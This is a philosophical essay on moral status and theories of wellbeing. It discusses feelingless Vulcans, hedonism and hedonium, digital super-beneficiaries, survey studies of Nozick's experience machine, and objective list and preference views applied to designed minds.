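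The premise about wellbeing rests on the popular idea that something can't be good for you if you are completely indifferent to it. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) adapts an example about Stan, a city lawyer who sincerely believes that small-town life near his family would be best for him but becomes glum whenever he visits. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about what is good for him.

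To support the premise about pleasure, Smithies uses a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want music or news, doesn't enjoy turning radios on, and doesn't think any good will come of it. The state explains why he reaches for the switch, but it gives him no reason to turn the radio on. Smithies concludes that being motivated to do something isn't enough for really wanting to do it, and that the man doesn't really want to turn on the radio because he has no disposition to feel pleased at the thought of it playing. If this is right, a Vulcan physicist has no more reason to do physics than the man has to turn on radios.

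Chalmers is inclined to say that the radio man does want the radios on and has at least some reason, if not an especially good one. His better answer is that Vulcans differ from the radio man because they believe it is important to understand gravity or help their families, while he has no such belief about radios. Quinn himself thought that such a belief was what the radio man lacked. Smithies objects that beliefs about value can't provide reasons of their own. An unjustified belief can't justify an action, and a justified one only passes on the reasons that support it. Chalmers answers that one could argue in the same way that our beliefs about mathematics must rest on something other than belief. Philosophers have familiar responses to that problem, such as appealing to intuitions or to beliefs that need no further support, and he thinks these work equally well for beliefs about value.

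This is a good reply to the claim that Vulcans have no reasons to act, but it doesn't show that they have wellbeing. A person can have an excellent reason to keep a tedious promise even if keeping it isn't good for her, and a Vulcan's reasons for doing physics might all be like that. Mogensen takes a similar view. He thinks that either a feeling or a judgment of value can make an action sensible, so a being without feelings could govern its own life by rational reflection. But he also thinks that nothing could be good for such a being, because it would be emotionally indifferent to everything. He argues that it could still have moral status, because we owe other people respect for their authority to run their own lives, as well as concern for how well those lives go. It could then be wrong to interfere with a Vulcan's plans even though she had no wellbeing to lose.

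### The blob and the pure thinker

If being conscious is enough for moral status, simple conscious beings have it as well as sophisticated ones like Vulcans. Smithies imagines a Blob that drifts around on the ocean floor. It sees things and sometimes thinks "That is red", but it can't act, and it doesn't care whether it sees red things or even continues to exist. He can't see how anyone could make its life better or worse. Similarly, if an accident were going to leave him permanently comatose, he would not prefer a future with one monotonous tune in his head to a future with no experience at all.

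Chalmers discusses an even simpler blob, which has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing else. He is somewhat inclined to give it a little moral status, but he isn't sure. Smithies thinks consciousness can't be good for a being that doesn't care about it. Chalmers doubts this, and adds that if the blob were rational enough, it would find its experience attractive. But a blob that rational would be a rather different creature, so it is unclear what its attitude could tell us about the original. If Chalmers had to exclude the blob, he would grant moral status to any being with conscious thought, conscious agency or feeling, and to no others.

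Smithies's own Blob would still qualify, because it thinks. Chalmers is tentatively attracted to the view that any consciousness gives a being partial moral status and that conscious thought gives it full moral status, the kind that humans have. On this view, a drifting creature would have full moral status because it thinks "That is red", which is a lot to grant. Chalmers concedes that he might need further conditions for full status if other animals turned out to have conscious thoughts.

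The philosopher Luke Roelofs has proposed that moral status requires conscious motivation, meaning conscious states that move a being to act. These states include pleasure and pain, and also a Vulcan's conscious judgment that her research is worth doing. The requirement would therefore admit Vulcans and exclude passive blobs. Chalmers finds it much more tenable than requiring feeling, but worries that it is still too narrow. He imagines pure thinkers, which have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics and philosophy but no senses, feelings or motivation to act. He judges that killing one would be a very serious wrong, comparable to killing an ordinary human.

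Roelofs could reply that a pure thinker presumably wants to think about mathematics, which is a kind of conscious motivation. A real counterexample would need a thinker whose thoughts simply occur, without the thinker wanting or trying to have them, and Chalmers admits that it isn't clear this is possible. Even if it is, such a mind begins to resemble the Blob, except that it has mathematical thoughts, and Chalmers's verdict about it is much less compelling.

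### From Vulcans to zombies

Shepherd argues that anyone who grants moral status to Vulcans will be under pressure to grant it to zombies too. He rejects the idea that Vulcans matter simply because their experience is rich, and looks for a better explanation.

Consciousness might put a Vulcan directly in touch with valuable things, such as a friend's kindness or the beauty of a sunset, but on one influential test, we are in direct touch only with things whose existence we can't doubt. These include our own experiences and perhaps ourselves, but not friends or sunsets. Without pleasure, few of a Vulcan's experiences seem valuable. (Shepherd's short list includes the sense of selflessness in intense meditation.) If ordinary knowledge of what is valuable is enough, without direct contact, then zombies can have it too, since a zombie can know that a painting is beautiful or that self-sacrifice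 is noble, and plan accordingly.

Vulcans may matter because they are agents with projects, but zombies have projects too. Roelofs thinks that empathy with zombies is a mistake because they claim to feel things they don't feel. Shepherd therefore imagines a Z-Vulcan, which is an unconscious version of a Vulcan and has no false beliefs about its own mind. It asks us to appreciate only its desires, goals, values and plans. Shepherd finds no good reason to think that we owe empathy to a Vulcan but not to a Z-Vulcan.

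Chalmers can treat Vulcans and Z-Vulcans differently without contradicting himself. If consciousness enables other goods to have value, as he suggests, the same goal can matter in a Vulcan but not in a Z-Vulcan. Shepherd considers the suggestion that agency matters only in combination with consciousness, and finds it ad hoc. Chalmers's suggestion is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share his intuitions, so he avoids Shepherd's conclusion without really answering the challenge. Because he is unsure about zombies, the challenge threatens his position less than that of someone who is certain that Vulcans matter fully and zombies don't matter at all.

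Smithies agrees with Shepherd that it is hard to grant moral status to Vulcans while denying it to zombies. Shepherd is tempted to grant it to both, although he thinks all the main positions are still reasonable. Smithies denies it to both. He can give a simple reason for excluding zombies, which is that nothing matters to a being that can't feel. But he also has to accept that killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive doesn't wrong the Vulcan.

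### A galaxy of Vulcan scientists

Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion stars with ten billion Vulcans living around each, or 10²¹ Vulcans in all. None of them has ever enjoyed or suffered anything, but they study the universe, teach their young and help struggling colleagues because they judge these things important.

If only feeling counts, the galaxy contains no wellbeing. The C in C × G has to stand for affective consciousness, and it is 0. For a hedonist, one contented dog would have more good in its life than all 10²¹ Vulcans together. (Smithies isn't a hedonist, and he allows that consciousness may have some value that isn't value for anyone, so he need not put the total at exactly zero.)

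If any conscious thought counts, the galaxy has 10²¹ inhabitants, each of whom matters about as much as a human. C is then 1, but we still have to work out G. A hedonist would say it is zero, while someone who counts knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires could give it a very high value. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a good human life is worth 10 points and that 6 of them depend on feeling. On the total view, the Vulcans' lives are then worth 4 × 10²¹ points, compared with 10²² for the same number of happy humans.

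The answer is the same if conscious motivation counts, because the scientists consciously pursue their work. If they stopped pursuing anything and their theorems merely occurred to them, C would fall to 0 on this view, although it would still be 1 if conscious thought were enough.

On Mogensen's view, it would be wrong to conquer a galaxy already inhabited by conscious beings that feel neither pleasure nor pain, since they have authority over their own lives. But if nothing is ever good for them, we can't justify creating such a civilisation by pointing to their wellbeing.

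None of these views favours the Vulcans over an equally large and accomplished civilisation whose members also enjoy their lives. Someone might still choose the Vulcans out of caution, because beings without feelings can't be miserable.

Designers of AI systems could face a version of this choice much sooner. Chalmers notes that engineers have standard methods for building in something like perception and thought, and that there are standard proposals for what perceptual consciousness in a machine might require. There is little agreement about how to build in feeling, though one speculative idea equates it with the reward that some systems learn to maximise. AI systems might therefore think consciously before they can feel, and designers who believe that only feeling matters might leave it out to avoid causing suffering. Nobody could harm or wrong such machines if Smithies is right, but if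 Chalmers is right, they might have the same moral status as humans, and treating them as tools could be a moral catastrophe.

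## Pleasure as the only good, and the future it recommends

For a hedonist, the Vulcan scientists' lives would become good if they started to enjoy their work. But their lives would be equally good if they gave up physics and got the same enjoyment from lying in warm baths. A hedonist deciding how to use a galaxy would therefore prefer whichever life took fewer resources to support.

### What hedonism says

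Theron Pummer (2017) defines hedonism as the view that pleasure is the only thing "non-derivatively good for individuals", and pain the only thing non-derivatively bad for them. Something is derivatively good for a person if it helps only by leading to something else. On this view, winning a Nobel Prize can be very good for a physicist, but only through the pleasure it brings her and the pain it prevents. Pleasure includes every experience that feels good, from a warm bath to the satisfaction of following a proof.

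Bentham also believed that only pleasure and pain motivate us. The encyclopedia article *Hedonism* calls this psychological hedonism, and it is a separate claim from hedonism about wellbeing. A man who wanted his name on a building after his death more than he wanted any pleasure would be a counterexample to Bentham's psychology, but a hedonist about wellbeing can reply that he wants something that will do him no good.

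Hedonism in this sense doesn't determine how to compare worlds with different numbers of people in them, or whether anyone should create happy lives. A hedonist who cared only about himself could ignore the far future.

### Why pleasure might be the only good

Most of hedonism's opponents agree that pleasure is good for people, as Pummer points out. They deny that it is the *only* thing that is. An argument for hedonism therefore has to show that nothing else is good for people, and the well-known arguments have difficulty showing this.

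One argument for hedonism starts from direct experience. Someone with a migraine doesn't need a theory to know that it is bad, because the badness seems to be part of the feeling. Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, argues that we can observe the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain in this way, and that our idea of something being good in itself comes from such experiences. If she is right, hedonists can explain how we know what is good, while people who think knowledge or friendship is also good in itself need another explanation.

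This is good evidence that pleasure is good, but much weaker evidence that nothing else is. The pleasure of a massage doesn't include a feeling that friendship has no value of its own. The hedonist needs a further premise, that we can learn what is good in itself only by feeling its goodness, and no feeling shows that premise to be true either. Kammerer's doubts about introspection also apply here, because the argument relies on our observing our own pleasure correctly.

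A second argument for hedonism comes from Sidgwick, who asked readers to imagine the other supposed goods without any enjoyment. A friendship in which neither friend has ever liked the other's company seems rather empty, and so does a symphony that bores everybody. But hedonism doesn't follow, given Moore's principle of organic unities. Enjoyment may be necessary for a friendship to have any value without accounting for all of its value.

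Hedonists also have to explain why nearly everyone believes that knowledge, achievement and friendship are good in themselves. Sidgwick thought that these things are extremely useful for producing happiness, and that people generally admire them roughly in proportion to how useful they are. He also noticed that people who aim only at their own pleasure tend to get less of it. A tennis player has more fun if she wants to win. So even if hedonism is true, we should expect happy people to want many things for their own sake.

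The philosopher Roger Crisp has suggested that our ancestors had good reason to praise and reward whoever got useful things done, and that we may have inherited their admiration for achievement without having the same reason for it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend much of Sidgwick's ethics in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), likewise use evolutionary explanations to discredit some of our moral intuitions.

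But evolution also explains why we like pleasure. Animals that enjoyed eating ate more and left more offspring. If an evolutionary origin discredits our belief that achievement is good, it might discredit our belief that pleasure is good too. The hedonist can answer that we feel the goodness of pleasure directly rather than merely believing in it. Most of the case for hedonism then rests on the argument from direct experience, which doesn't show that pleasure is the only good.

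### From pleasure to hedonium

Suppose hedonism is true all the same. To work out what a rich civilisation should do with its stars, we need four more premises:

1. The better outcome is the one with the larger sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. (This is the total view.)
2. The civilisation has a fixed amount of energy to spend.
3. Of all the ways to turn energy into pleasure, one produces the most per unit of energy.
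4. A second copy of that arrangement produces as much value as the first, and so does every copy after it.

If a civilisation has total energy *E* and the best arrangement yields *H* units of pleasure per unit of energy, the most pleasure it can produce is *E* × *H*. It reaches this maximum only by spending all its energy on that arrangement.

The loss can be very large. Suppose that happy, humanlike lives yield 1 unit of pleasure per joule and the best arrangement yields 1,000. A civilisation that spends 99% of its energy on humanlike lives and 1% on the best arrangement gets an average of 10.99 units per joule, 10 of which come from the 1%. That is about 1.1% of what it could have had.

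Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, gave the best arrangement its name. He started with "computronium", a term for matter that does as much computing as physics allows. Computronium that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy is hedonium. (He called its opposite dolorium, and expected the two to be equally efficient, though Knutsson replied that hardware for producing pain might be cheaper or easier to make.)

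Shulman pointed out that the Sun gives off vastly more energy than all the life on Earth uses, and that animal nervous systems use only a fraction of the energy life uses. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and put even a modest share of its resources into hedonium, a hedonist adding up the total pleasure could ignore every human and animal on every planet. She could probably also ignore the computers doing other work, even if they were conscious and fairly happy.

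The definition of hedonium allows it to have a mind, though people often imagine it as mindless, blissful goo. Shulman allows that pleasure might require some connection to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection. If it does, hedonium must include enough of a mind to supply them. A hedonist would leave out anything else that uses energy without adding to the pleasure, such as detailed eyesight or knowledge of French, but would keep the machinery the hedonium needed for power, repairs and defence.

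Many people reject the premise about copies first, but a hedonist doesn't strictly need to want copies. If several different arrangements tied for producing the most pleasure, she could have variety without losing any pleasure. She would have no reason, however, to give up any pleasure for variety. Hedonism and the total view together therefore recommend the future that Yudkowsky and Soares described as a tragedy, in which the smallest brains capable of pleasure fill the galaxies.

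### Super-beneficiaries and Welfareans

The American philosopher Robert Nozick had already used a similar idea as an objection to utilitarianism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined "utility monsters", which gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism seems to require us all to sacrifice ourselves to them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could be real utility monsters. They prefer the more neutral term "super-beneficiary" for any being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing.

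"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which digital minds might outdo humans, and six of these matter to a hedonist. Software is quick to copy, so a digital population could grow far faster than ours. Digital minds might also need less energy. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. Digital minds could run thousands of times faster than a brain, but a mind running at double speed needs about twice the hardware, so this helps a hedonist less than it seems to. They could also spend more of their time enjoying themselves, and they might feel pleasures that no human brain can produce.

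The sixth way concerns the size of a mind. The best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds if wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources a mind requires, and a few gigantic minds if it grows faster. Minds of about human size would be best only if something special happened at our scale, which Shulman and Bostrom find a little suspicious. Even then, our brains would have parts that use many resources but add little. Much of the human cortex processes sharp visual detail, but blind people seem to be as fully conscious as anyone else.

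The remaining ways apply under other theories of wellbeing. On the preference view, a designer could give digital minds desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire for at least fourteen stars to exist, or perhaps give them superhumanly strong desires. On the objective list view, digital minds could have more knowledge, more ambitious achievements and more deep friendships than humans can. So the conclusion that humans are an inefficient way to produce wellbeing doesn't depend on hedonism.

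*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes one fair criticism. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be an individual who gets more out of resources than any human could. Being easy to copy doesn't make each individual better at this. It only means there could be a great many of them. The distinction makes no difference on the total view, because only the sum matters, but it does matter to someone who thinks that one person's large need has a stronger claim on us than many people's tiny needs.

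Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would have us give them everything and let humanity die out when it is no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving them everything. It could also be nearly as good for us as keeping everything, because 0.01% of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies is two million galaxies.

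Michael Dickens (2025), in *Will Welfareans Get to Experience the Future?*, argues for such beings from the premises that the value of wellbeing grows roughly in proportion to its amount and that humans are not morally special as a species. He admits that these premises are controversial and doesn't try to prove them. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were the best possible beings at having wellbeing, so the best universe is probably full of something else. He calls these beings Welfareans rather than "hedonium" because "hedonium" sounds to him like a substance, when it is supposed to be the most valuable possible kind of conscious being, and because he doesn't want to assume hedonism.

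Dickens worries that hardly anybody will make them. Unlike existing people, who can look after their own interests, beings who don't exist yet can't ask anyone to create them. He expects people who want to fill the universe to choose humans, their own descendants or members of their own religion, though most people don't want to fill it with anything, which might leave plenty of room. He guesses that the future will be less than 1% as good as it could have been, even if humans do very well. He also thinks a correct theory of ethics would probably forbid taking other people's resources to fix this.

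Readers of his essay suggested reasons for hope. One pointed out that many groups that once had only a few eccentric advocates now have a lot, so Welfareans might gain supporters as moral understanding improves. Another thought that people would use new technology to make themselves more like Welfareans. Someone also objected that a billion copies of one wonderful experience aren't a billion times better than one. Dickens disagreed, but replied that he doesn't need copies, since the accessible universe might hold 10⁴⁰ beings with different experiences, all nearly as good as the best.

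### How good an experience can get

How much better hedonium would be than a happy human life depends partly on how intense pleasure can become, and human experience may be a poor guide to that. Shulman and Bostrom note that an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, whereas no single meal or sexual encounter improves those chances nearly as much in the same time. Selection for overwhelming pain was therefore stronger than selection for overwhelming pleasure. Our pleasures also evolved to depend on hunger and to fade with boredom and tolerance, which leads us to move on to other activities. A designer of digital minds could ignore these constraints and try to make pleasure as attractive as the worst pain is repellent.

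This argument gives a reason why we might not have reached the limit, but it can't show where the limit is, or whether brains like ours are already close to it for some physical reason.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure how widely human experience already varies. They hypothesize that our most intense pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as our mildest. A scale from 0 to 10 would hide such a range if people took a 10 to be only ten times as intense as a 1. In 2019 they surveyed people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 97 responses after removing 13 that seemed to come from bots or people who weren't trying.

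Respondents named their most, second most and third most pleasurable experiences and rated each on a slider from 0 to 10. They also said how many times as intense the first was as the second, and answered the same questions about pain. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain, so at least half said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. If seven such twofold gaps separated a person's mildest experience from their most intense, the most intense would be 128 times as intense as the mildest. In simulations, a distribution with many extreme values fitted the answers better than a bell curve did.

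Answers like these are evidence that people remember their peak experiences as far better than the rest, and that a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't let them express this. More than 85% of respondents described a bigger gap in words than their slider scores implied. But either the slider may compress the differences between intense experiences, or people may exaggerate when asked "how many times" better something was. "Twice as good" may just mean "a lot better". Some answers were plainly confused. Of the 77 people whose statements about pleasure were clear enough to analyse, 13 had given their second most intense pleasure a higher slider score than their first.

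The survey also relies on memories that may be decades old, covers only humans, and can't show that one person's "twice" means the same as another's. If a peak human pleasure is a hundred times as intense as a mild one and uses no more energy in the brain, a mind that stayed at the peak would produce pleasure a hundred times as efficiently as one that was always mildly content. But asking people about their best memories can't show whether any mind could stay at that peak or go higher.

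### Nozick's experience machine

The most famous objection to hedonism comes from the same book as the utility monsters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the version Nozick published in 1989. Friendly and trustworthy aliens offer you a machine that will give you whatever experiences you want for the rest of your life. It could feel exactly like writing a great poem, or loving someone who loves you back. You wouldn't remember plugging in. Everyone else has the same offer, so nobody needs you to stay behind. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things and not merely have the experience of doing them.

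The argument against hedonism has three premises:

1. Life in the machine would be more pleasant than life outside it.
2. Most people judge that they would nevertheless be worse off in the machine.
3. The best explanation of this judgment is that something other than pleasure, such as contact with reality, is good for people in itself.

Hedonism is therefore probably false. (A bolder version says that reality must be good in itself simply because most people value it, but that doesn't follow. Most people value money too.)

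The first premise is true by stipulation, but readers don't always accept it. When the philosopher Dan Weijers tested Nozick's story on students, about a third of those who refused the machine had rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the professional philosophers who chose reality either resisted the story or added something to it, compared with 39% of other people.

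Surveys appear to support the second premise. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, found that 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of philosophers, about 77% said they would not enter the machine and about 13% said they would. But the argument requires people to judge what would be best for themselves, and some respondents were thinking about others. One of Weijers's students mentioned responsibilities to other people, and a philosopher in Löhr's study wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Nozick told his readers to set such concerns aside, but that is hard to do.

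### Status quo bias

Most of the recent dispute is about the third premise. People often prefer to keep things as they are for no good reason, which psychologists call status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment that gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then offered them a free swap. Only about 10% accepted, although roughly half the students should have received the item they liked less. People who refuse the experience machine may likewise prefer their current life just because it is the one they have.

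One way to check is to reverse the story. Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, and asked whether they would like to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when he told them nothing about their real lives. Only 13% did when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 50% did when he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

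The Monaco result is the most interesting. The artist's life is real and presumably very pleasant, so hedonists and people who value reality both have reason to choose it, yet half the students chose to stay where they were. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real, and he still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). But his evidence was fairly thin. Only 24 students read each story, so 13% means three people, and none of them read Nozick's original story.

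Staying may also not be irrational, since unplugging would mean losing everyone you know. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) describes this reply from the philosopher Basil Smith, who argues that people were sensibly holding on to the relationships and places they valued. The reply helps hedonists less than De Brigard's own explanation does, because it suggests that people care about something besides pleasure, even if that something isn't reality.

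*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) suggests that relationships make a large difference to whether people would enter an experience machine. Weijers offered 140 Americans a hypothetical permanent place in a machine that would make life vastly more enjoyable, and 42% thought that accepting would be best for them. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% said they would accept, although they would meet only simulated versions of the people they loved. They may have thought a convincing imitation of company was good enough, or they may have wanted to avoid loneliness, which a hedonist also counts as bad.

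In Weijers's most careful attempt to remove the biases, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. When asked what was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on everyone else, 54.5% of respondents chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's story.

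Status quo bias explains only part of that difference of about 40 percentage points. Weijers attributed 16 points to removing irrelevant factors, such as doubts about whether the machine works, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to making the machine as familiar to Boris as reality. He concluded that the Boris story gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism and similar theories.

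### What is left of the objection

Someone can choose the machine for Boris without being a hedonist. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that they could think reality is good in itself but that a much larger amount of pleasure outweighs it. This would also explain why De Brigard's students were much keener to avoid the prison than Monaco.

To separate the two views, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. In this version, 73 of 81 people, just over 90%, said he should choose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would still be safer or more pleasant.

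A hedonist would say the two lives are equally good, but Rowland's survey didn't offer that answer. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people said it made no difference, and that most explained that reality matters in itself. A better objection, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the freebie problem. If choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, even somebody who is 99% sure of hedonism should choose it, in case hedonism is wrong. So the result shows that people give reality some weight, but the weight could be tiny.

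De Lazari-Radek and Singer have another reply to such comparisons. Crisp described two lives that feel exactly the same. In one, a person really writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, while in the other a machine supplies the experience. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that we prefer the first life because it does more for the world, which makes it morally better but not better for the person who lives it. Rowland asked his respondents what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else, though some may have found it difficult to ignore other people.

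The Boris story with unequal pleasure avoids the freebie problem because the machine would give him far more pleasure than reality. About 45% of people still chose reality for him. If hedonism were true and everyone saw it clearly, nobody would. The experiments have therefore weakened the claim that almost everyone rejects the machine, but many people still reject it after Weijers has removed most of the known biases. Their responses are modest evidence against hedonism, which the machine once seemed to refute. A hedonist can attribute the remaining 45% to undiscovered biases, but she would need some independent reason to think so.

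All these machines give people the appearance of a full life, with friends and projects, which hedonium might not. The closest anyone has come to asking the public about hedonium is a study that Kelly Inglis carried out at a Chinese university and published in 2021. She described a world in which every being that can feel is permanently connected to a machine that gives a constant heroin-like high, with no simulated world, and asked whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes. Some of the others may have imagined that it would be boring, which it couldn't be for anyone inside, or thought of real heroin addicts. Asking what we should all try to achieve also invites moral objections unrelated to how well those lives would go for the beings living them.

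## Flourishing and caring: goods beyond pleasure

Most of the people Inglis surveyed thought a world of permanent highs would be a poor future, and anyone who agrees has to explain what it lacks. Philosophers who reject hedonism mostly answer either that it lacks goods such as knowledge and friendship (the objective list view) or that few of us want to spend our lives on something like heroin (the preference view). Both answers seem reasonable for people like us, but they are harder to apply to beings whose desires somebody has designed.

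### Knowledge, virtue and the use of our abilities

On the objective list view, some things make a life better even if the person who has them neither wants nor enjoys them. Most lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure, and many also include the appreciation of beauty.

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross gave a simple argument for such lists in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagined two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure and pain, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious people, and thought the virtuous world was obviously better. He then imagined two worlds equal in both pleasure and virtue, and judged that it would be better if the inhabitants understood the laws of nature well than if they understood them badly. (Virtuous people usually make one another happier, so to keep the pleasure equal we have to give their world some unrelated misfortune,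 such as more disease.)

A hedonist who ranks worlds by their total pleasure must say that the worlds in each pair are equally good. But Ross's comparisons have the same weakness as Rowland's version of the Boris story, since they don't show how much pleasure it would be worth giving up to understand physics better. They also leave open whether the better-informed world is better because its inhabitants have better lives, or because knowledge has final value even when it doesn't benefit the person who has it.

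According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross's list of intrinsic goods contained virtue, knowledge, pleasure and justice, by which he meant happiness in proportion to virtue. He thought of the first three as states of mind, and of justice as a relation between virtue and pleasure. If he meant conscious states of mind, none of these goods could exist in Bostrom's Disneyland, which has no conscious beings.

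A list of goods doesn't explain why some things belong on it and others don't. Thomas Hurka offered an explanation in *Perfectionism* (1993): it is good in itself to develop the capacities that make us human, which are our bodily abilities, our ability to form reasoned beliefs and our ability to make plans and carry them out. Knowledge is good because it develops our ability to form beliefs, and achievement is good because it develops our ability to plan. Hurka could also explain why some knowledge is worth more. A law of physics accounts for a vast number of facts, so understanding it uses our reason far more than knowing how many tiles are on the bathroom floor. Pleasure is not a good in itself on this strict version of the view, though Hurka's later book *The Best Things in Life* (2011) includes it as one good among several.

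Perfectionism says that a good life consists in developing your own nature, which becomes awkward when someone can choose a being's nature. An engineer could build a mind whose whole nature is to count to ten, and it would reach perfection in a few seconds. A perfectionist can reply that reasoning and planning are good in any being, whatever its nature. That seems a better view, but it no longer uses human nature to explain why these things are good, and so becomes a list of goods.

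The hardest case for all these views is a good that the person who has it doesn't want. Imagine a chemist who has made important discoveries, speaks five languages and has loyal friends, but doesn't care about any of it. She would happily exchange it all for a small garden and no visitors. By the standard of the list, her life is going very well and would get worse if she moved to the garden. Many people find this hard to believe, because something she doesn't care about at all doesn't seem to be good *for her*. By the same standard, a civilisation might fill a galaxy with minds that prove theorems they find dreary, and judge their lives to be rich.

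Derek Parfit suggested a compromise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Perhaps hedonists and defenders of the list are each half right, and what is good for people is to have worthwhile things and also to want and enjoy them. This accounts for the chemist and the dreary theorems. Applied strictly, however, it implies that enjoying something worthless does a person no good, which seems wrong about a baby who laughs at a spoon. On a milder version, every pleasure would count for something, and knowledge or friendship would add more only when the person welcomes it.

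### Getting what you want

The preference view avoids the problem of unwanted goods. If the chemist prefers the garden, and would still prefer it if she knew what both lives were like, then the garden is better for her, whatever anyone else thinks a good life is.

But some desires don't seem worth having. Parfit imagined that someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug that will make you wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose. The drug gives no pleasure. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unsatisfied for about an hour, and you will always have plenty of the drug. If satisfying strong desires makes a life better, the injections would improve yours every day, yet hardly anyone would accept the offer.

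Parfit's solution was to count only preferences about your life as a whole. By this standard, the drug makes your life worse, because you would rather not live as an addict, however reliably you got your dose. But an engineer who designs a mind from scratch can also choose its preferences about its whole life. She could make a being that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example, and that wholeheartedly approves of having lived for this. Giving the being more information wouldn't solve the problem, since it could know everything about stars and still want the same thing.

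A defender of the preference view might refuse to count desires that somebody implanted because they were easy to satisfy. That rule would be hard to apply fairly, because parents also try to give their children desires that life is likely to satisfy, and most of us think they are right to. The addict had earlier preferences that the drug overrode, whereas the designed being never had any others. The defender could instead exclude desires for trivial things, but then she needs a standard of what is trivial that doesn't depend on what anybody wants, which would amount to an objective list.

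### Three futures and three theories

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill explain in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) why these disputes have made little practical difference so far. Today we mostly help people by giving them useful things such as money, health or education. A woman who recovers from malaria will probably feel better, learn more, see more of her friends and get more of what she wants, so hedonists, list theorists and defenders of the preference view can all agree to fund the treatment. People also tend to want and enjoy the goods on the list. But this overlap depends on what humans happen to be like. A civilisation able to design minds could produce bliss without knowledge, or satisfied desires without much pleasure.

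Consider three futures with equal populations:

- In the first, blissful machines feel intense pleasure all the time. They know nothing, do nothing and have no friends, and their only desire is for the feeling to continue.
- In the second, people do research, raise children, fall out and make up. They feel a moderate amount of pleasure and don't always succeed.
- In the third, beings have a few simple wishes, such as for the stars to keep shining. Every wish comes true, but they feel very little.

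| Future | Hedonism | Objective list view | Preference view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blissful machines | Best | Poor, if pleasure by itself can add only so much | Their single desire comes true, so good if it is strong enough |
| Striving people with moderate pleasure | Much worse than the machines | Best | Good, but many desires fail |
| Beings whose every wish comes true but who feel little | Barely better than nothing | Barely better than nothing | Best, if what counts is the share of desires that come true |

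The hedonist's column is the simplest, since it counts only pleasure. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each machine feels 100 units of pleasure, each striving person 10 and each wishful being 1. The hedonist then ranks the machines far ahead, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on this view the striving people would be a tremendous waste of resources.

The objective list view doesn't automatically favour the striving people. If their knowledge, friendships and achievements are worth 50 units per person, each of their lives is worth 60 in total, while each machine's life is worth 100 from pleasure alone. A list theorist who adds up all the goods would therefore agree with the hedonist. Giving knowledge more weight would help only until someone built machines that felt even more pleasure. To rank the striving people first in every such case, she needs to limit how good a life containing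 only pleasure can be. If the limit were 20, each machine's life would be worth 20, less than the 60 for each striving person's life.

Ross's more drastic solution was that no amount of pleasure is worth as much as any amount of virtue, so trillions of machines in ecstasy would be less valuable than one kind action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a consequence that is very hard to accept. A world with a great deal of pain would be better than one with a great deal of pleasure if somebody in the pleasant world had committed one extra minor sin. A limit on the value of pleasure by itself seems much more believable.

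The preference view gives different answers depending on how we count. Suppose each striving person has 100 equally strong desires, of which 70 come true, while each wishful being has 10 and all of them come true. The wishful beings do better if we compare proportions, 100% to 70%. But if we subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones, the striving people do better, 40 to 10. A designer could easily reverse this second ranking by giving each wishful being a thousand separate wishes that come true, one for each of a thousand stars.

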